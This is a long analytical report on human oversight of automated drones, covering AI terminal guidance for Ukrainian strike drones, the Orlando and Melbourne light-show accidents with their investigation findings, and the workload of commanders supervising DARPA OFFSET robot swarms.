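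The ministry added that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. This is an increase in the number of hits, so it could come from using more drones rather than from better software. For example, if 1,000 guided drones score 500 hits in one month and 10,000 score 5,000 in a later one (invented figures), hits rise tenfold but the hit rate stays at 50%.

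### Where the figure of 70 to 80 per cent comes from

The best-known claim about these drones is that guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It comes from the CSIS study, which cites agreement among several interviewees from different military organisations and companies. The study does not give the number of flights or compare similar missions with and without guidance. The figures are estimates by people with relevant experience, some of whom work for companies in the industry, and nobody appears to have measured them in a controlled way.

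CSIS also calculates the gain loosely. Its summary figure of three to four times fits a rise from 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, but a rise from 10 per cent would be seven to eight times. The same study gives success rates of 10 to 15 per cent for most small FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. The success rate with guidance would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as that of the skilled pilots.

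A similar figure had appeared earlier as a forecast. In a July 2024 Reuters article published by Kyiv Post, Brave1's head of AI, Max Makarchuk, said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor repeated the prediction that autumn. By March 2025, people were citing almost the same number as an achieved hit rate. Without flight data, it is impossible to tell whether the people CSIS interviewed had seen such rates themselves or were repeating a number already well known in their industry.

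The baseline is disputed too. Makarchuk's range for ordinary units is roughly three times CSIS's range for most missions, and the 43 per cent in Jajcay's log fits Makarchuk's range better. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in hit rates, because jamming varied along the front and Makarchuk said the rates were constantly falling. The sources may also differ in whether they count missions that never took off. The choice of baseline greatly changes the estimated improvement.

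Experience with AI guidance was also limited in 2024. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones that year and that only 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, although Bondar cautioned that the number might be much higher. If units gave the few guided drones to their best crews, or saved them for the most heavily jammed targets, the success rate would reflect those choices as well as the software.

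Breaking Defense later made a larger claim, calculating that if half of Ukraine's drones had guidance and each was three or four times as likely to hit, the result would be "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If the total number of drones stayed the same, total hits would rise only by a factor of 2 to 2.5, because half the drones would hit as often as before and the other half three or four times as often.

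More recent reports describe wider use but do not include the missing measurement. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. He says its large-scale use began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range drones. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters that without the software, his crew could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. People in the industry told them that the software often still needed improvement and its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

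Novices would probably gain the most, because software that takes over the hardest part of the flight would help a pilot who hits 10 per cent of the time far more than one who hits 50 per cent. Jajcay puts the standard Ukrainian pilot course at about five weeks and says that its graduates still need practice at the front. According to CSIS, people can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day.

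### When guidance does better than a pilot

An example with invented numbers shows why good evidence has to include whether the link worked. Suppose a pilot hits 80 per cent of the time when the link works and never when it fails. The link fails in 60 per cent of approaches, always after the pilot has marked the target. The guidance software hits 70 per cent of the time whether the link works or not.

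| Who steers after the target is marked | Link holds (40% of approaches) | Link fails (60%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Software | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pilot, with software taking over if the link fails | 80% | 70% | 74% |

The software does more than twice as well overall, although it does worse than the pilot when the link holds. If *f* is the share of approaches in which the link fails, the pilot hits 0.8 × (1 − *f*) of the time. This equals the software's 0.7 when *f* is 0.125, so the software is better only if the link fails in more than one approach in eight. A trial on a test range where the link rarely fails could therefore correctly rank the pilot first, even if the software does better over a month at the front.

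Shared control does best in this example because the pilot steers while the link works and the software steers when it drops. The advantage is small, however. If the software failed to take over in more than about one in ten of the approaches where the link dropped, letting the software steer every approach would have been better.

None of these percentages counts a wrongly marked target as an error. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 approaches, the pilot marks something that should not be attacked. About 3 of the 32 hits from hand flying would then be on wrong targets, compared with 7 of the 70 hits from guidance. The proportion is the same, but guidance hits more than twice as many wrong targets for the same number of approaches. A pilot with a working link might also notice the mistake on the way in and turn away, but with guidance the pilot can no longer do this once the link is lost.

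### Cable instead of software

Fibre-optic control avoids radio jamming by sending commands and video through a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone. The pilot steers all the way to the target and can abort at any point while the cable is intact. Fibre-optic control therefore protects against the same link failures as terminal guidance while keeping the pilot in control, but it does not reduce piloting errors.

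The cable can also cause failures. Jajcay, who did not use these drones himself, reports that the cable can snag on obstacles and may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. Several pilots he spoke to resisted using these drones. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers describe awkward spools, problems unwinding the fibre and early models that crashed for no obvious reason. One crew's vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and the usual range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometres, although some teams flew farther.

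If the pilot in the earlier example flew by cable, the 80 per cent hit rate would apply to every flight in which the cable held. The overall hit rate would be higher than the software's 70 per cent as long as the cable failed in fewer than one flight in eight. Nobody has published a breakage rate that would establish whether real cables are that reliable.

The comparison also depends on cost. Jajcay puts an ordinary FPV sortie at about $500 and says that in 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range. A $500 drone that hits 43 per cent of the time costs about $1,160 per hit. A $1,000 cable drone would need to hit 86 per cent of the time to match it. If jamming reduces the ordinary drone's hit rate to 20 per cent, its cost per hit rises to $2,500, and the cable drone needs to hit only 40 per cent of the time. Makarchuk estimated in Kyiv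 Post in 2024 that a simple targeting system cost about $150 per drone, so guidance could justify its cost with a much smaller improvement in hit rate.

Fibre has become far more expensive since then. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports a rise from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre. Fibre for a drone with a 30-kilometre range can now cost nearly $1,000, and some manufacturers are turning to wireless control and Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300 each. Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive* dates the rise from spring 2026 and attributes it to demand from AI data centres as well as the war. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost* (2026) said in May that the price of a 50-kilometre spool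 had risen from $300 to $2,500 and that units were using fibre less.

Purchases of fibre-optic drones still rose. Ukraine's military received 374,000 of them through its procurement agency in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received more than 92 per cent of that number again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In January, an official told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up no more than 15 per cent of drones along the front. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September they made up 70 per cent of the drones used by the National Guard, up from about a fifth. The two shares cover different forces, so they do not measure growth along the whole front. But they suggest that at least one large force found drones flown by a pilot over a dependable link worth paying for, even as AI guidance spread.

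### Wrong targets and the case for keeping the operator

Ukrainian specialists who favour more automation still mostly want a person to choose the target. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), one expert warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could suffer a system error and endanger friendly troops or civilians, with nobody able to stop it. He expects operators to guide drones to the target area even when software takes over from there. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman adds that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. A damaged tank, a captured tank and a tank whose crew is surrendering may all match the same example.

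Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company works with a human in the loop for some functions and on the loop for others, but that a human should make the final decision. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in the article Kyiv Post published that he expected AI control systems to need a human in the loop to prevent errors in target selection.

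Reports about Russian drones support this caution. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, and that their target recognition makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). OBOZ.UA (2026) quotes him as saying the system often produces false positives and nobody should ever use it without a human. He gives no error rate, and his warning concerns software that finds targets, which is harder than following one a pilot has marked.

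The two tasks are becoming less distinct. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system had learned to recognize cars and motorcycles, so if he placed his mark roughly, the system would move it onto the vehicle. This corrects a common execution error. But when two vehicles are close together, the same feature could move the mark from the right one to the wrong one, and if the link has dropped, the pilot may never know.

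Human control prevents wrong strikes only when the people in control want to avoid them. The Institute for the Study of War notes that an FPV pilot sees the target in real time and should be able to take more care to spare civilians. Yet Russian FPV pilots have hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry found that these tactics amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

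Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, argues in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) that the human in the loop is largely an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This is a strong objection to software that proposes targets for a person to approve, since automation bias may lead the person to accept them. It is weaker when a pilot finds and marks the target before the software does anything, because there is no machine judgement to defer to.

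The rules leave responsibility partly open. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a human to verify targets, and soldiers decide mission by mission whether to use automatic guidance, according to RBC-Ukraine's report on the Brave1 trial (2026). But UNITED24 Media reports that the country has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Investigators can examine a pilot's decision to mark the wrong vehicle. But if the pilot marks the right one and the software drifts onto another after the link fails, they would have to decide whether the pilot, the commander who allowed the attack or the company that supplied the software was responsible, possibly without video of the last few hundred metres.

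## Drone light shows and the failures of pre-programmed flight

In a drone light show, hundreds of small drones with coloured lamps follow a fixed script at night to form moving pictures above a crowd. These shows are the most common use of large groups of pre-programmed drones. Accidents in Melbourne in 2023 and Orlando in 2024 led to official investigations detailed enough to show where a scripted flight can go wrong.

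### How a show works

*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on the Melbourne accident, gives the fullest description of a show system. Designers use separate software to compute a path for every drone, made up of timed waypoints and colour changes. On the day of the show, the crew lays the drones out in a grid, imports the file of paths into a laptop and sends each drone its own path over Wi-Fi.

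After launch, each drone flies its path independently. The Melbourne drones came within about 1.5 metres of each other and had no sensors for avoiding collisions, so only accurate positions and timing kept them apart. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres. The crew sets up a receiver at a fixed point on the ground to measure the error in the satellite signal, and correcting for it reduces the drones' position error to centimetres.

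The crew also draws a geofence around the show. In Melbourne, a drone that crossed it would turn back automatically, and its motors would shut down if it stayed outside. An exclusion zone beyond the fence is kept clear of spectators and should be wide enough to contain any drone that falls.

The pilot is on the loop, meaning they supervise the flight and can intervene. In Melbourne, the pilot could tell one drone or all of them to hold position, return to the launch site or land directly below. The crew could also fly a drone with a hand controller or cut its motors. But the ATSB warns that returning every drone to the launch site at once would probably cause many collisions, because the drones cannot detect each other.

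Hand flying is not a realistic alternative. A show with 500 drones would need 500 pilots, all judging gaps of a metre or two in the dark from the ground. If two drones 1.5 metres apart drift towards each other at a closing speed of 3 metres per second, they collide in half a second, which barely gives a pilot time to react.

Fleets have grown well beyond 500. WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones* reports that Sky Elements, the Texas company that flew the Orlando show, set a record in 2024 with a bird made of 2,484 drones. In a statement quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*, the company says that millions of people see its shows each year. Neither figure helps establish how often shows fail, and accident reports can't establish it either, because they leave out the shows that went well.

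### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements set out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, on a small peninsula in Lake Eola. The sky was clear and the wind light. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, about five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the show, and then rebooted the whole fleet. Two drones still showed faults, so the crew removed them and launched the rest.

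The drones rose in uneven layers. As they moved towards the first picture, some shifted position and height and collided with others, and several fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives flight data from the NTSB's final report, published on 15 September 2026. The drone that hit the boy flew for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and then descended, reaching 106 kilometres an hour before it crossed the geofence. Its last recorded speed, at impact, was about 72 kilometres an hour. FOX 35 Orlando says the pilot lost control of 43 drones, but the NTSB's preliminary counts of recovered and missing drones total about 48. Either figure is roughly a tenth of the fleet.

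According to the preliminary report, the crew had not sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths, and the show's centre was misaligned. According to the final report, as described in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the centre entered in the software was about 5 metres from the intended point, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths. Several paths crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.

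The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres. WDBO reports that the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

Twelve days before the accident, the company had reduced its standard geofence buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. The larger buffer was less safe because it put the fence 4 metres farther out, which left less room between the fence and the crowd. This error probably mattered much less than the misalignment, because the drone that hit the boy would have covered 4 metres in about a seventh of a second at its top speed.

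The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the place where the drones actually stood.

### Chances to stop the Orlando show

People had at least seven chances to prevent the accident or limit it:

1. When the company changed its geofence standard, someone could have checked that every show laptop had the new value.
2. During set-up, a second person could have compared the centre and heading on the laptop with the grid on the ground.
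3. After the crew adjusted the centre, a count would have revealed that two drones had not received the change. WDBO does not say whether these were the two that the crew later removed.
4. When some drones rejected their data and the crew rebooted the fleet, the pilot could have delayed the show and restarted the checklist.
5. Before the countdown, the crew could have confirmed that every drone had the launch file.
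6. When the layers rose unevenly, the pilot could have told the fleet to hold or land.
7. After the collisions, the pilot could still have ended the show.

Stopping before take-off would only have delayed the show. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows in three years, later told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have changed the outcome.

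Stopping the show was harder once the drones were in the air. The pilot judged that pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air would be more dangerous than letting them finish. The ATSB's warning about calling back a whole fleet gives this judgment some support. The remaining drones landed without further trouble, but that does not prove the decision was right, because the crew had just seen that some of the paths were wrong. Ending the show after the collisions would probably have been too late to help the boy.

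### Melbourne, July 2023

During a test with ten drones the night before the Melbourne show, the pilot found that the programmed launch location was wrong, the kind of mistake that caused the Orlando accident. But the wind that night was well above the drones' limit of 8 metres per second, so the crew only hovered the drones at 10 metres and did not test the route.

At 17:54 on 14 July, a crew member measured a gust of 15 metres per second at ground level, almost twice the limit. The last reading, at 18:17, was 7 metres per second. The pilot pointed out that the crew had not measured the wind at show height, where it was likely to be stronger, but launched 13 minutes later without another reading.

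The ATSB reconstructed the flight from a recording of the laptop screen:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command, which starts a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones show errors for being out of position |
| About 18:31:10 | Another 78 have shown the same problem |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet starts moving out over the harbour |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot tries to make the fleet hold position but has not selected any drones |
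| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every connected drone |
| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices a drone flying away, and the copilot then cuts its motors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The laptop loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The best time to land the fleet was during the roughly 45 seconds it hovered above the launch site. By the end of the hover, about a quarter of the drones had shown position errors. But under the operating guidance, the pilot was only to monitor these errors, and to bring a drone back only if it kept moving farther from its planned position.

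As the fleet moved out, the wind rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the drones faced about five times the force they would have met at their wind limit. Even at full throttle, the motors could not both hold the drones in place and provide enough lift, so most of the fleet sank into the harbour. The company lost 427 of its 500 drones, and divers recovered 236.

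The laptop had displayed the wind speed throughout. The wind reached the limit within ten seconds of the launch command, but the software gave no alert, and neither pilot knew about the display. A software update had added it a few months earlier, and the company had no process for checking that its pilots knew about new features. The pilot told investigators that the show would probably have ended early if the display had been noticed.

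A company wind plan, updated five weeks earlier, allowed the pilot to send up a single drone to test the wind at show height. Neither the pilot nor the copilot used this option. The plan was in an appendix to the event documents, and the checklists did not mention it. One checklist called for a wind reading every five minutes in the last half-hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity".

The pilot had little spare capacity. A boat's mast blocked the planned route, so the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show, with help from a colleague on the phone. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the task could have done it in about five minutes. The pilot was also dealing with the client and doing some of the copilot's work.

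The pilot was also under pressure to fly. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes and would not move the slot, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind, and the pilot had flown more than 30 without incident. Even if one show in 20 went wrong, a pilot would have about a one-in-five chance of flying 30 without trouble.

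The exclusion zone was effectively 47 to 54 metres wide, but the company's own table required 70 metres for a show 122 metres high, and this one was due to reach 126 metres. The ATSB calculated that containing drones in wind at twice the limit would have required a zone more than 100 metres wide. The small zone did not cause the accident, but it left people on the nearby jetties with less protection than they should have had.

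### Did the automation fail?

The known faults in Orlando were in the data and settings, not in how the drones flew. These were set-up errors, and they were also shared errors because one wrong centre affected paths across the fleet. In Melbourne, the crew had corrected the launch location, but the weather made the flight plan impossible to carry out. Launching in those conditions was a judgement error, and failing to notice the wind display was a supervision error.

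Both accidents therefore began with human mistakes that better software could have caught. The Melbourne laptop had a wind measurement and the drones had a published wind limit, so software could have compared the two and triggered an alarm while the fleet was still above the launch site. The manufacturer told the ATSB that such an alert was technically possible. The Melbourne software also showed each drone's position before launch. If the Orlando software had the same information, it could have blocked the launch of a show whose centre was 5 metres from the grid.

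Neither check requires AI. More autonomy in flight might have prevented some collisions in Orlando by letting drones sense and avoid their neighbours. But drones that dodge each other in a tight formation can also overshoot and create new conflicts. In Melbourne, sensing neighbours would not have helped, because the motors were not powerful enough for the wind. Drones that measured the wind and stayed at the launch site could have saved the fleet, but a fixed rule would be enough for that.

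An accident in Britain was a clearer case of technical failure. According to the AAIB, the country's air accident investigator, the altitude estimate of one drone in a 540-drone show went wrong, possibly because a worn motor was causing vibration. The faulty estimate indicated a descent, so the drone added thrust and climbed to 196 metres. Its motors cut out automatically once it was outside the geofence, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the 60-metre safety area. The cut-off worked, but the drone still fell where spectators could have been standing.

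### New rules for stopping a show

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Sky Elements exempts the company from the rule of one drone per pilot and permits shows of up to 18,825 drones at a site in Texas. It replaces some of the pilot's discretion with fixed limits:

- If five or more drones behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land them.
- If three drones hit the outer geofence, the pilot must land the show immediately.
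- The same applies if any drone catches fire, or if two collide and do not respond with their normal emergency procedure.

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Vector Aerial Systems, an Ohio company that may fly up to 600 drones, contains the same limits that apply to Sky Elements.

The collisions in Orlando would probably have required the pilot to land the show. In Melbourne, the five-drone limit would have applied about half a minute before the fleet left the launch site, if being out of position counts as abnormal behaviour. With a fixed limit, the pilot does not have to weigh the audience's disappointment against a growing list of errors. Landing hundreds of drones that cannot detect each other is still dangerous, so operators also need a landing procedure that works for the whole fleet.

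Both waivers also require a second licensed pilot to agree to the final plan and sign the checklist, although Sky Elements may use a "virtual co-pilot" process for one class of drone. Any change that could affect the flight paths or geofence requires a new checklist. These requirements address the Orlando errors, but a second pilot does not guarantee an independent check. The Melbourne show had two pilots, and the copilot, who was also the company's chief remote pilot, repeatedly said that conditions were suitable for launch.

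Vector's waiver allows a different kind of geofence, a bubble with a 4-metre radius that moves with each drone along its path. A drone that leaves its bubble lands automatically. This should catch a drone that the wind blows off course, as in Melbourne, but it would not catch one that accurately follows the wrong path, because the bubble would follow that path too.

The waivers require a final wind check within ten minutes of launch, but they do not require anyone to measure the wind at show height. The Melbourne company now measures the wind there by sending up single drones before each show. It also requires two pilots approved by the aviation regulator, sets several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue, and limits interruptions before launch. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alert and that the company make sure all its pilots understand software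 changes.

Some shows can wait for better weather. Action News Jax's *Symphony in the Sky* describes a touring show with more than 1,000 drones that moved its Friday performance in Jacksonville to Sunday because of the weather. The Melbourne show could not do this because it had a single 15-minute slot.

Both FAA waivers require companies to report every quarter how many shows they flew and how many dropouts, collisions and injuries occurred. If the FAA published those totals, readers could calculate failure rates, which they can't do from accident reports.

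### Who answered for the accidents

The FAA's first action, in December 2024, was to suspend the waiver that let Sky Elements fly many drones with one pilot, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap*. WOGX reports that the agency later allowed the company to resume flights over the Universal Orlando theme park. The FAA also suspended the pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the Lake Eola show, according to a summary of its enforcement work (FAA, 2026).

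The boy's mother sued Sky Elements and the City of Orlando. In September 2026, FOX 35 Orlando reported that the parties had reached a confidential settlement, which still needed a judge's approval. Sky Elements accepted the NTSB's findings and said that its procedures "were not followed that night". It now locks the flight settings and requires two certified pilots at every show, independent checks of the show's settings, and larger safety zones.

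The NTSB named the pilot in its finding of probable cause, but that finding does not establish legal liability. According to WDBO, the NTSB also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify critical settings before launch. A court might have had to divide responsibility among the pilot, the company and the city, but a settlement would leave that undecided.

The waivers assign some of the responsibility in advance. Each names a "Responsible Person" who answers to the FAA for the safety of the operation, and makes the pilot responsible for supervising the show. The ATSB's findings in Melbourne covered not only the pilots' decisions but also the company's training and the manufacturer's wind display, which gave no audible alert.

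Investigators can reconstruct a scripted flight unusually well. The Orlando drones carried memory cards that logged their flights, and the Melbourne laptop recorded every command. These records provided evidence of what people had set up and what the drones then did. Investigators of a drone strike may not have such evidence.

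## One commander and more than 100 robots in the DARPA OFFSET trials

The pilot of a light show can supervise 500 drones because, if all goes well, none needs a new instruction after take-off. But when drones search a town, they find things, lose contact, run low on power and need new tasks, so someone has to keep giving orders. The number of robots one person can handle then depends on how often and for how long each one needs attention.

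### The theory of fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) and the later *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calculated fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again.

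Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that runs alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 90/10 + 1 = 10. While it works alone, the operator can spend 10 seconds on each of nine others and return just as the first one needs help. The operator has no spare time at that limit, because ten robots need 100 seconds of attention in every 100 seconds.

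If one commander gave each of 100 robots 10 seconds of attention in turn, each robot would work alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes, between turns. The small drones in the OFFSET trials could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so each would have had to fly most or all of that time without help.

The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none affects how well another performs. They also extend the idea to mixed teams, where one robot that needs frequent attention can keep the operator from attending to the others in time. This happens if nine robots can each work alone for 90 seconds but the tenth can do so for only 30.

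Switching between robots also takes time. If the operator needs five extra seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, interaction time rises to 15 seconds and fan-out falls from 10 to 7.

Olsen and Goodrich give other reasons why people may manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. Operators have to remember the state of each robot, and each robot takes more effort as the team grows. Robots get in each other's way, and an operator who does not trust them will check on them too early. A high neglect time can also be misleading, since a slower robot takes longer to get into trouble but gets less done.

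In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, the largest manageable team always equalled or exceeded fan-out. Its size depended on how much the two times varied and how the operator scheduled the robots. A simulated operator forgets things or loses trust only if the model includes those effects, so this result does not rule out such limits in human operators.

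### How a play became a set of tasks

OFFSET, short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, was a five-year programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aimed to deploy up to 250 air and ground vehicles in a built-up area. Two teams, led by the defence companies Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built swarms and tested them in mock towns on army bases. The last exercise was at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

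Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that the Raytheon team deployed up to 250 vehicles at once. The team's entire fleet had only 183 real vehicles, 139 drones and 44 ground robots, according to Brown and Adams (2023) in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. The 250 must therefore include the simulated vehicles that the team added, which the commander controlled in the same way as real ones.

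The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the actual vehicles. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, who studied the commanders' workload, compares the job to that of a quarterback in American football. The commander picks a ready-made "play" and makes small adjustments to suit the situation. To inspect the outside of a building, for example, the process went roughly like this:

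1. The commander selected the building and the surveillance play.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, picked the nearest free drones with suitable cameras. It needed four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. Each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres and worked out its own route.
4. The four drones assigned to the walls descended, often to within a few metres of the ground, and looked for markers.
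5. The drones flew back to where they had started. If one ran low on power, it could ask for a replacement to take over its task.

The commander could also launch a mission plan, a set of plays that the team had prepared before the shift. The swarm combined pre-programming with autonomy, because the drones still chose their own routes. The commander supervised the swarm and gave new orders when something changed.

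The Northrop Grumman team used a different method, described in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023). The operator drew a symbol on a map, and software matched the symbol to a play and broke the play into simple tasks, such as moving to a point. The robots then bid for the tasks. In one test, the team launched up to 100 vehicles at once and judged that the operator could command them effectively, but it did not publish workload measurements.

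### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. The study has data from 12 of the 20 shifts the team flew at the last exercise. Four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because of rain.

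The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. It combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

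Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The paper's figure is 3.2 per cent, apparently the result of dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

The figure is rough, mainly because visual workload wasn't measured. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of one person supervising one drone. A commander struggling to follow 80 icons therefore got the same visual score as one waiting for a launch. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress probably pushed some scores too high, because a racing heart looked like physical effort even when the commander was hardly moving.

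Overload did not rise steadily with the number of vehicles, as these seven shifts show:

| Shift | Commander measured | Planned vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | Second | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 13 November | First | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16 November | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | First | 31 real | 0% |
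| 18 November, 10:00 | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | First, sharing command with the second | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

The highest rate came from a shift with only 26 simulated vehicles. The largest swarm produced no overload, but two people commanded it and the researchers measured only one of them. Weather, network faults and mission plans also changed from shift to shift, so isolating the effect of swarm size would take controlled experiments, not just this table.

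The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles and counts every vehicle used during a shift, not the number moving at one time. On 16 November, the commander used 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total for the shift reached 103 after the team added simulated vehicles, which made up at least 12 of the 103.

### What caused the overload

Official visitors watched the start of the 16 November shift, and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. Many drones blocked each other above the launch area. The commander would normally have waited for them to get clear on their own, but this time began issuing orders early to free them. During the visit, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent afterwards.

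The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Hardly any real drones had flown by then. The network had failed repeatedly, and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a system that was still not working properly.

Choosing vehicles one by one was another cause. In an early shift that mixed real and simulated drones, the dispatcher assigned both kinds to the same tasks. The first commander had to select only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. Both commanders also found it tiring to switch between the headset and conversations with colleagues.

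The first commander described another occasion when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A drone moving at 5 metres per second travels 150 metres in half a minute, so its icon could have been on the wrong side of several buildings.

### Failed launches, blocked drones and falls

Adams and colleagues do not give an overall rate of failed launches or unfinished tasks. On 18 November, the two commanders used 110 of their 190 real and simulated vehicles, but some of the other 80 may never have received an order. Some launches clearly failed, as when a commander ordered five drones to take off together and only one did.

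The most serious fault came on 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles per hour (45 kilometres per hour), the strongest the team had experienced on a shift up to then. The commander launched the mission plan at 13:31, but the display received no position data. Almost immediately, drones of one older model, the 3DR Solo, began to fall. The commander was meant to be on the loop, but could not see the drones' positions or start recalling the rest until 13:37. The wind probably tilted the drones that fell beyond a set limit, and they stopped correcting. This looks like a shared error, since they were all the same model.

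Many other drones blocked each other's way. Brown and Adams explain that satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the drones needed wide gaps. A drone with no clear route hovered and tried again, using up its battery. The commander could nudge it to a different height, or stop it and give it another task.

Before the exercise, the team calculated that the launch area could hold 206 vehicles at the minimum safe spacing, 34 fewer than planned. Earlier exercises had shown that vehicles often needed twice that spacing to avoid congestion. Doubling the spacing in both directions leaves room for only about a quarter as many vehicles. One remedy was to launch in waves 90 seconds apart. The problem came from the size of the launch area, so a more capable commander would not have solved it.

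### Why the number of robots may matter less

Adams argues that one person can supervise many robots if the robots can recover from most problems themselves. In the interview with Oregon State University, she says that workload rises while a commander prepares a play and drops once the play is issued. Launching a finished mission plan hardly changes the workload, because the commander only presses a button.

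This changes the fan-out calculation, because the commander spends time per play rather than per robot. Suppose a play takes 30 seconds to prepare and keeps five drones busy for ten minutes. One person can then run 600/30 + 1 = 21 plays, or 105 drones. If the dispatcher malfunctions and the commander has to choose the drones by hand, preparing a play might take two minutes. The limit then falls to six plays, or 30 drones.

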